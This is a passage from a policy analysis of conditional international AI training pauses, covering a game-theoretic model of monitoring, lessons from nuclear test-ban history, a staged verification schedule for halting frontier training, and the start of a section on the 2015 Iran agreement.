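| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They cannot support it at all |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and monitors verify this | 25.5 |

(The 31.8 is a limit of the calculation. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and by then the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.)

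Each of the first two months that a country needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A pausing company would therefore have good reason to keep its staff and data ready, although a rival might take this as a sign that the company doesn't expect the pause to last.

Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. Gan assumes that it reduces the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then gets 2.6 from pausing and can afford more monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The agreement still lasts longer if verifying the research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

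Growing computing power drives the whole process. Gan treats that growth as given, but a pledge could limit it. If the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, the window in his model would stop shrinking. This would make a long pause more expensive, because they would have to give up or postpone the ordinary commercial uses of those chips. But large new clusters are among the easiest things for monitors to see.

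### Rivals that are closer together

A follower that depends on the leader for most of its progress is in a weak position to cheat. Rivals that are nearly equal have less time to catch each other cheating.

Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has the same research capacity as the leader and learns nothing from it. The follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Since 4.4 months is below the critical window, the countries cannot support a pause even on the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and they could at least begin a pause.

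A smaller change also has a large effect. If diffusion accounts for 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the window starts at 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5.

If the two countries are exactly equal, the one that cheats is ahead immediately, and no monitoring can prevent that. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other country can't recover. Gan measures this lead in months of progress at full speed. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, but it can't start if six months is enough.

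He also tries giving the countries unequal chances of winning a race. If the leader expects 55% of the control instead of half, the agreement ends at month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9. The follower's smaller share makes a pause less valuable to it and cheating more tempting, so it needs closer monitoring but is willing to pay for less.

This is bad news for pledges between companies, because the leading laboratories in one country may be only a few months apart. Gan's figures don't describe any real companies, though, and two laboratories under the same government could probably get better monitoring for less money than two hostile states.

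### How far to trust these numbers

The results are sensitive to the payoffs. Gan says he chose these for illustration and had no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control. The calculations above assume that governments see fairly mild risks of catastrophe, 10% to 40%. The rest of his model uses a much grimmer scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if they pause together for 36 months.

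When Gan uses these higher risks, a race becomes so dangerous that a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement therefore holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

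A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a pause easier to support. If a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but the countries gain so much less from a pause that they can support it only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 5.3.

It would therefore be a mistake to write 18.9 months into a treaty. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the date, because with growing computing power and frozen models, the response window got shorter in every version Gan tried.

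He also assumes that overtaking the leader is very valuable in itself, but his own simulation gives some reason to doubt this. If the follower trains in secret from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. This follower therefore has little reason to cheat unless it can do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as a military or cyber operation.

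The model leaves out false alarms, although real monitors would raise some. For a rough estimate of their effect, suppose there is a 10% chance that a false alarm ends the pause and starts a race. The average value of complying then falls from 2.5 to 2.35, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 39%, and the critical window grows from 6.89 to about 9.8 months. The response window would shrink to that length around month eight. The risk of a false alarm therefore does harm beyond the possible loss of the pause, because it makes cheating more attractive beforehand.

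Even if every condition holds, the countries may still race. If each expects the other to cheat, neither gains by complying. A country that pauses gets 1.0 at best, after catching its rival, and otherwise 0.6, while racing gives it 1.0 straight away. The joint pause and the race are both equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its behaviour alone. Monitoring makes the joint pause an equilibrium but doesn't ensure that the countries reach it. A public signature and a common start date may help by giving each country a reason to expect the other to stop. A signature could therefore be quite valuable alongside monitoring, even if it would be worth little without it.

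The price of monitoring is probably the weakest number in the example. Gan assumes the countries can buy any detection rate at a fixed price, although some of the tools don't exist yet. At that price, deterrence uses up 57% of what each country gains from pausing at the start. Rodriguez and Cox give a much lower figure for Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified deal between the United States and China. The initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These sums don't convert into Gan's units, but they suggest money may not be the main obstacle. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window would be only about three weeks.

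### When monitoring threatens security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about costs. It treats the budget for monitoring as negligible compared with the cost of arming or war, and argues that the information monitoring reveals is usually what prevents agreement. An inspector who checks that a military base has no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

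In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. An agreement must give the second state enough access to deter the first from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterrence requires more access than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, however much both states would like to save the money.

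Coe and Vaynman find that states could always make a deal if monitoring revealed nothing of value beyond whether they were complying, and that the monitoring would never have to be perfect. This holds even if cheating is very tempting and the response would be slow. With close enough monitoring, a state that cheats gains no head start, so the monitoring state is no worse off than without a deal. Gan's agreements can fail under those conditions because his countries have to pay heavily for monitoring.

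Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct inspectors. The most contested sites were his palaces and the offices of the agency that had hidden the weapons and also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even when there were no weapons to find. Senior American officials mostly took his refusal as evidence that he had weapons.

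A pledge that treats a refusal of access as a breach can lead to the same mistake, unless an honest rival could safely grant the access the pledge demands.

States have often avoided the problem by limiting only what they could observe from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to agree on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were.

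When inspections are necessary, negotiators can sometimes make them less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and place, as part of a ban on intermediate-range missiles. It later realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. For one factory, American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations but judged the monitoring good enough.

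Soviet leaders had also come to believe that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Vaynman's more recent book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. A level of access that a rival refuses this year may therefore be worth proposing again after a change of government.

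AI data centres have some of the worst features of Coe and Vaynman's hard cases. The same cluster can serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a monitor who checks how a country uses its chips could also learn how fast it can mobilise them, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement, because software that can detect a banned training run in power readings may also be able to infer a laboratory's research schedule from them. A government also has to worry about what a rival could extract from stored data years later.

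Gan acknowledges that his model leaves out this loss. We can add it roughly by counting lost secrets as part of the burden of monitoring. At the start of the pause, each country is only 0.638 better off than in a race, so a country would refuse to join if monitoring exposed secrets worth more than that to it. With a loss of 0.3, the agreement would begin but would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9. The case for waiting for verification would also weaken, because a verified pause would be worth less, even though the rival's signature would be no more trustworthy. At a 30% chance of compliance, verification would have to be about 50% likely to arrive to justify waiting, up from 27%.

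This still understates the problem, because the secrets a country reveals during inspections also help its rivals. Suppose that what a country learns from inspections would raise its payoff in a later race from 1.0 to 1.5. It would then have less to lose if it cheated and got caught, so deterring it would require a 41% chance of detection instead of 32%. Reaching 41% might require giving inspectors more access, which would reveal more secrets.

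Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether each state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep spies out, and Iraq's experience suggests that keeping spies out is difficult. Coe and Vaynman also expect better sensors to help where they allow monitoring from outside. They expect open societies to reach agreements more easily because rivals already know more about them.

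Daley also argues that the monitored country should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, a requirement he calls filterability. A meter that reports only whether a cluster is training would help meet this requirement if both sides could inspect the meter. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that the same could be done for frontier computing against a determined state. He proposes that governments, companies and independent scientists start testing now how much each system detects and how much it reveals, before negotiators commit to positions that depend on the results.

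## What nuclear testing shows about each condition

Governments have been trying to stop nuclear testing since 1958, sometimes by trusting each other's announcements and sometimes by insisting on verification first. Because weapon designers use tests to learn whether a design works, a test ban slows the development of new weapons but leaves the old ones in place, much as a pause in AI training would leave existing models in use.

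| Episode | Promise | What activated it | What outsiders could observe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958–61 | No tests | Matching announcements and the start of talks | Tests in the atmosphere and larger underground ones | It held for 34 months, until the Soviet Union openly resumed |
| Treaty of 1963 | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Almost every banned test | All three moved their tests underground |
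| Soviet moratorium of 1985–87 | No Soviet tests | A Soviet decision, with extensions meant to depend on the United States | Larger tests from abroad, and smaller ones once American instruments were in Kazakhstan | The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed |
| Treaty of 1996 | No nuclear explosions anywhere | Ratification by 44 named states | Explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more | It is not in force, but only North Korea has declared a test since 1998 |

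### The moratorium of 1958–61

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests. It had just completed an intense series, and it reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with a series planned for that spring. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the promise was in headlines and the condition "in small type".

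That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out which tests monitors could detect. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records, reports their conclusion that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a suspicious event needed an inspection.

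Eisenhower made his own conditional pledge the next day. The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under the White House's *Statement by the President* (1958), he would extend the pause a year at a time only if an agreed inspection system was working. The first year therefore relied on a rival's word, and any extension was supposed to require verification. All three nuclear powers rushed through more tests in September and October, before the talks opened on 31 October.

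The Soviet Union then exploded two more devices in the first days of November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its offer but that it would hold off on testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests stopped. Time magazine reported that the United States had halted its own tests "primarily on good faith", a basis the administration had ruled out a year earlier.

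Nobody ever built the inspection system. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the pledge expire and promised only to announce any new tests in advance. Still, neither side tested, largely because neither wanted the blame for starting again. The pause thus long outlasted both of its written conditions, which shows that a party may not restart even when a clause lets it.

The moratorium also had gaps. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower reserved the right to "laboratory-type experimentation", and American weapons scientists secretly ran dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Moscow complained that a member of the Western alliance was still testing.

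On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost immediately. In April 1961, the head of the CIA had told President Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a small secret test, but no good evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union conducted any such tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, so inspectors would not have prevented the breach.

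The United States was not ready to respond in kind. Kennedy wanted his first test to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the one his officials could arrange by 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until April 1962, partly because Kennedy was reluctant to approve them. After 1963 the United States kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready for an emergency return to atmospheric testing. This programme cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. A party that can't improve its monitoring can still pay to be able to restart sooner.

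### The argument over the number of inspections

A seismometer records both earthquakes and underground explosions, and in the 1950s seismologists often could not tell small ones apart. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of the unexplained events in the Soviet Union. The two sides argued for three years about how many visits a year this required.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
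|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| After August 1963 | 7 | None |

The figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events above a certain magnitude, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose 20 of the 100 at random and always recognised a test site, they would have a 20% chance of discovering a single secret test and a 68% chance of discovering at least one in a series of five. With seven inspections, these chances would fall to 7% and 31%. With three inspections, they would fall to 3% and 14%.

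These figures are rough. Inspectors could have used intelligence to choose what to inspect better than at random, but Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection had a "very small" chance of finding anything.

The Americans misjudged the number of Soviet earthquakes, which mattered as much as the number of inspections. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts reported that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had assumed. In July 1959 Eisenhower heard that inspectors would have to examine about 1,715 events a year to have a good chance of catching small tests, and he concluded that control of underground testing looked impossible. The analysts' estimate was too high "by a significant factor". The Soviet delegation had challenged their figures, but the work was so secret that nobody found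 the mistake for years.

By 1962 better research had lowered the estimate, and the West reduced its demand accordingly. According to an official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the agency believed in 1965 that three inspections a year would provide the same detection capability as seven would have in 1963. (By the simple arithmetic above, this would require the number of unidentified events to fall from 100 to about 43.) Khrushchev had offered three, but he withdrew the offer once the 1963 treaty was signed.

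Khrushchev's objection to inspections was mainly about spying rather than seismology. He often maintained that more than three would be "tantamount to spying", according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed society.

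Kennedy was privately prepared to accept five or six inspections. But the two sides also had to agree on how inspectors would work, and Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough.

### The 1963 treaty and the tests it allowed

The negotiators could not agree on how to verify some tests, so they eventually left those out. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspectors, because each country could monitor these places with its own instruments. Kennedy had already announced in June that the United States would conduct no more atmospheric tests as long as others refrained. The compliance condition in that pledge worked because atmospheric tests were easy to observe.

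The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that underground tests remained legal as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Both superpowers sometimes broke this rule when gas escaped from a test. The National Security Archive's *State Department Officials Pointed to Soviet "Technical Violations"* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that kept the leaks out of public dispute. A pledge that ended at the first violation, however small, would probably not have lasted long.

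The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not slow the arms race much. It made underground testing routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop their weapons. China and France refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

In 1965 the disarmament agency proposed applying the same approach underground. A new treaty would ban only tests above seismic magnitude 4.5, because a good network could identify all but about nine seismic events a year above that level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union was already ahead in large weapons and could use the permitted tests to catch up in small ones. A limit based on what monitors can detect may favour whichever side gains most from the activity it still allows.

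### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Soviet Union reversed the usual order by pausing first and asking the United States to follow.

The Reagan administration refused. It argued that the Soviet Union had just finished its own series of tests, that nobody could verify a complete ban well enough, and that the United States needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The dispute over a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons made agreement harder. That treaty was stuck in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as an article listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* puts it.

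Those accusations rested partly on American estimates of the size of Soviet explosions. Analysts based the estimates on experience in Nevada, where the rock deep underground absorbs more seismic energy than it does in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an American test of the same yield, and some of the apparent violations were probably false alarms.

Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times anyway. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near Soviet and American test sites. By July American scientists were recording at the first of three stations in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign monitors on its territory for decades, but it let in this private group without a treaty.

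Data from the stations showed that the region's hard rock carried seismic waves well, which made small explosions easier to detect. This addressed part of the American objection about verification, but the administration still wanted to keep testing, and it carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and had the American scientists switch off their instruments during its tests.

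The Soviet moratorium failed to get the United States to stop testing, but it showed that a rival could accept intrusive monitoring before any agreement. In 1988 the two governments let each other measure a test at close range. The Senate finally approved the 150-kiloton treaty in 1990. The Soviet Union conducted its last test that year, and the United States conducted its last in 1992.

### The treaty of 1996

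The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It will enter into force only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when the treaty was negotiated, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia, the ninth state, revoked its ratification in 2023.

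The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 179 ratifications, but any one of the 44 states whose ratification it requires can keep it from taking effect. This rule protects each nuclear power from being bound while a potential rival is free to test. It also means that a condition based entirely on formal commitments can go unmet for 30 years, so an AI pause pledge that requires only rivals' signatures can fail to produce a pause, as can one that requires verification.

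Countries largely stopped nuclear testing without the treaty in force. They conducted more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The American moratorium rests partly on a 1992 law that banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which left the United States free to resume, but it chose not to, as it had in November 1958.

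Most of the monitoring system, too, has been built without the treaty being in force. Signatories set up an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, to prepare for entry into force, and it has completed 307 of 337 planned monitoring facilities, according to a February statement (CTBTO, 2026). The facilities detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a tenth of the five-kiloton threshold that the Geneva scientists had hoped for in detecting underground explosions.

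This partly supports the argument that signatures have to come before verification. Signatures were enough to get the instruments built, but the treaty allows short-notice inspections only after it enters into force. Some states that were willing to host a seismometer have been unwilling to commit to admitting inspectors.

North Korea provides the best test of the network. It conducted six declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the CTBTO (2026) reports in another statement that the network detected all of them. The network detected the first even though the explosion was probably smaller than a kiloton and many stations were not yet in place. Proving that an explosion was nuclear can be harder than detecting it, because proof may require finding radioactive gas. The stations found none after the 2009 test, and found some only 55 days after the February 2013 test.

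Reliable detection did not deter North Korea, which had never signed the treaty and announced its tests itself. Its tests also do not show how well the network would detect a small explosion that someone wanted to hide. India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, and outside seismologists found no trace of them.

### The dispute over a possible Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 a senior American official accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the official also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes and of hiding explosions by decoupling, which is setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

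The evidence for China's alleged 2020 nuclear test is thin. The CTBTO's network recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at the time of the alleged test, both far below its 500-tonne threshold, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause. Their estimated locations were more than a hundred kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). A seismologist at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR (2026) that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it could also have been an earthquake. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in the images.

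Decoupling makes the accusation difficult to disprove. Liang cites a 2012 report by the American National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test could then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. Monitors can sometimes detect explosions of only a few tonnes at old test sites, where they have recordings of earlier tests for comparison. But the tester can't know in advance how well the cavity will muffle the explosion, so relying on it is risky.

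China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia says it will resume testing only if the United States does so first. Each country's restraint now depends on what the others do, or on what its government believes they have done. If China did not test in 2020 and the United States resumed testing because it believed China had, a false alarm would have ended a pause of more than 30 years.

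Losey (2025) reports in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* that specialists expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. A country that is ahead could therefore lose more by testing in response to a violation that didn't happen than by overlooking a small one.

*The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that nobody had independently confirmed the accusation by October 2026. The association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites until the treaty's inspections become available. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has been pushing for mutual visits. The United States has also blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S.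 Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

### Were the demands for verification a pretext?

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it accused the West of using verification as a pretext to avoid an agreement, according to Bowdoin College's *Echoes of the Steppe*. There is decent evidence that some American officials did use it that way.

The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that American superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments", which is an objection to any test ban, however good the monitoring. Edward Teller, who argued that the Soviet Union could muffle its explosions, ran one of the two main weapons laboratories, which was keen to test new small weapons. General Gruenther, a State Department adviser, warned in 1959 that many people abroad saw the talk of detection problems as a "device to get out of the negotiations".

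The detection problems were real, though. The Geneva report, which Soviet scientists had endorsed, acknowledged that monitors would miss some underground tests. Brown wrote that Soviet scientists agreed in private that decoupling could work, then denied it in public sessions. Decades later, with much better instruments, the network still can't distinguish a bomb from an earthquake when the event is below a certain size.

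Eisenhower's science advisers, who had pushed for a test ban, believed the inflated earthquake estimates and passed them on, so the estimates fit neither explanation. A demand for verification made in good faith can still be much too strict, and secrecy makes the mistake harder to correct.

Motives are hard to establish even with the archives open. A more useful test is whether a government relaxes its demands as monitoring improves. The Kennedy administration cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven as the science advanced, which suggests that most of its senior officials meant what they said. The Reagan administration did not change its position when American seismologists began work in Kazakhstan. It had openly given other reasons for testing, so verification was at most one of several obstacles.

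Governments also disagreed internally about how much detection was enough. Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", while conservative senators insisted on an ironclad system. A negotiator who faces both can't easily tell which standard a deal will have to meet. If the pausing party writes down its required detection probability before the talks begin, its rivals can at least see whether it later demands a higher one.

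### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground that instruments in other countries can record. A training run produces no equivalent signal, and from outside a data centre it is hard to distinguish from ordinary use of a model. The approach of the 1963 test ban treaty, banning whatever outsiders can detect, would therefore cover little of AI development beyond the construction of very large data centres.

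A secret nuclear test is also worth less than a secret lead in AI might be. The National Academies report found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and some simple low-yield designs, and that tests of up to a kiloton could help improve more advanced weapons. A country would still need years to turn the results into a deployed arsenal, and its rivals would keep their own weapons in the meantime. The disarmament agency argued reasonably in 1965 that undetected tests would be "unlikely to have a significant impact upon the strategic balance", although the Joint Chiefs disagreed.

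A hidden training run, by contrast, produces a working system that its owner can copy and use at once, including for further AI research. The more harm a rival's cheating would do, the more likely its compliance must be to justify pausing on its signature. If being deceived did a quarter as much harm as in Gan's example, as it might with small nuclear tests, the required chance of compliance would fall from 21% to about 6%. The long success of unverified test moratoria is therefore weak support for an unverified pause in AI.

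AI is easier to monitor than nuclear testing in some ways. A nuclear test is over in a fraction of a second, while a large training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors have a chance to find it before it finishes. Bomb designers can dig a new test tunnel almost anywhere, but AI developers need advanced chips that only a few companies make.

Over time, however, verifying a test ban gets easier while verifying an AI pause gets harder. A one-kiloton explosion in a given type of rock shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1958, so every improvement in seismology has made the same test easier to find. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling as methods improve. Monitors could get better every year and still become less able to detect violations, and a fixed limit on computation would allow increasingly dangerous models each year.

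## Tying each step of a pause to stronger evidence

A pledge can have several triggers instead of one. Signatures might be enough to require both sides to list their data centres, while a complete halt to training waits until monitors are working. This approach, called staged conditionality, needs a rule for matching restraints to evidence. At each step, a party should take on no more risk than the evidence available at that point justifies.

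To apply the rule, a party has to estimate what it would lose if its rival cheated. For an AI pause, it can measure this in months of progress at full speed:

loss = the cheat's advantage in speed × (months to detect it + months to respond).

Suppose a cap on training slows honest developers to 60% of full speed, and a rival ignores it. The rival gains 0.4 months of progress on them every month. If detection takes four months and lifting the cap takes another half month, they lose 0.4 × 4.5, or 1.8 months. Under a complete halt, a rival at full speed would gain 4.5 months in the same time. A party that can tolerate losing two months could therefore accept the cap but not the halt with detection this slow.

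The formula assumes that monitors eventually catch the rival. A party also has to consider the consequences if they never do, which get worse with each step of the pause.

### A schedule for two states

Suppose one state has a six-month lead over the other and is willing to lose up to five months of it over the whole process. Suppose also that both states bind their leading developers through domestic law. The numbers below are invented placeholders that a negotiator would replace with better ones.

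| Step | Trigger | What both sides then do | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare | Both governments have signed and ordered their developers to comply | Report every cluster of more than 1,000 advanced chips, with its location, owner and power supply | Signatures and satellite images |
| 2. Cap | Inspectors have checked the declarations against sales records and visited a random sample of sites | Start no training run larger than the largest one finished before the signature, and add no large clusters | Chip counts, visits every three months and satellite images |
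| 3. Halt | Monitors are running at every declared cluster and have caught at least 80% of staged attempts to hide training | Stop all frontier training on a common date 30 days later, but keep serving users | Continuous monitoring of declared clusters, with whistleblowers and intelligence for hidden ones |
| 4. Continue | A panel finds no violation each month | Keep the halt in force | The same, plus repeated tests and searches for missing chips |

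| Step | Loss if the rival cheats | Time needed to reverse it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare | No training time, but the rival learns where the sites are | None, though nobody can take the information back | 60 days after signature |
| 2. Cap | 1.8 months | Two weeks | 6 months after signature |
| 3. Halt | About 3 months | Two months | 18 months after signature |
| 4. Continue | About 0.2 months for every month that a hidden project goes unnoticed | Two months | Renewal every 12 months |

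A signature is enough for the first step because that step doesn't require anyone to stop training. A false declaration is also useful to the other side, since inspectors may discover it before anyone has given up anything important.

Honest governments may find even this step difficult. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that smuggling could leave China unable to account for its own chips. American officials would then suspect a secret project, and China would be unable to prove them wrong. He thinks a deal depends more on China knowing where its chips are than on the United States knowing. A government could start counting its chips before it signs anything and offer amnesty to companies that register smuggled ones.

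The cap in step 2 could take other forms. Kokotajlo suggests limiting research to 20% of a company's computing power and leaving the rest for customers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most computing power for research that makes models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision. Any of these would be harder to check than a halt in one respect, because inspectors don't have to measure how large a run was when all frontier training is banned. The schedule still puts the cap first because a mistake at that step does less harm and developers can lift a cap while their clusters are running.

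At step 3, a rival can cheat by training at full speed in a declared cluster or more slowly in a hidden one. If monitors catch the training in a declared cluster within a month, the other side needs two more months to restart and loses three months in all. A hidden cluster takes longer to detect. In Gan's model, research speed at a given level of capability rises with the square root of computing power, so a rival that hid 5% of its research computing would work at about 22% of its former speed. If finding the cluster took a year and restarting took two months, the other side would lose 0.22 × 14, or 3.1 months.

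These losses add up, because a rival that got away with breaking the cap carries its gain into the halt. They total 4.9 months, just under the five-month limit. A party that checked each step against the limit separately could lose far more than it meant to.

The value of the 80% test in step 3 depends on who tries to beat the monitors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes a red team, a group that tries to defeat the system, with authority over the test plan and a duty to publish failures as well as successes. Without such a team, each government would be tempted to choose tests that its own equipment could pass.

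Finding no violations at declared clusters can't justify an indefinite halt. If nobody cheated earlier, a hidden project working at 22% of full speed would use up the five-month margin in about 22 months. The other side needs two months to restart, so the halt could safely last about 20 months. If searches for missing chips cut the hidden share of chips from 5% to 1.5%, the limit would rise to about 39 months. Each renewal should therefore require a new estimate of how many chips are missing.

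The deadlines need stated consequences. If step 2 is late, the panel publishes which state held it up, and the other state may stop updating its declarations. If the monitors aren't ready after 18 months, the cap ends unless both states extend it. Eighteen months is optimistic, since according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology that the AI Futures Project has in mind would take one to two years to get ready, and inspectors would still have to install it everywhere.

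### The Iran nuclear agreement

The 2015 agreement with Iran is the clearest modern case of a deal in which an inspectors' report triggered the main exchange. The parties had first tried this method on a smaller scale in an interim deal. From January 2014 Iran limited its uranium enrichment, and the other side released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil money in eight instalments. Two of these instalments, of $450 million each, depended on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirming that Iran had diluted agreed amounts of its more highly enriched uranium.

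Iran concluded the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union on 14 July 2015. It then took effect in stages:

1. **Adoption Day, 18 October 2015.** This came 90 days after the United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal, which gave legislatures time to review it. The United States issued sanctions waivers and the European Union passed the legislation to lift its sanctions, but neither had any effect yet.
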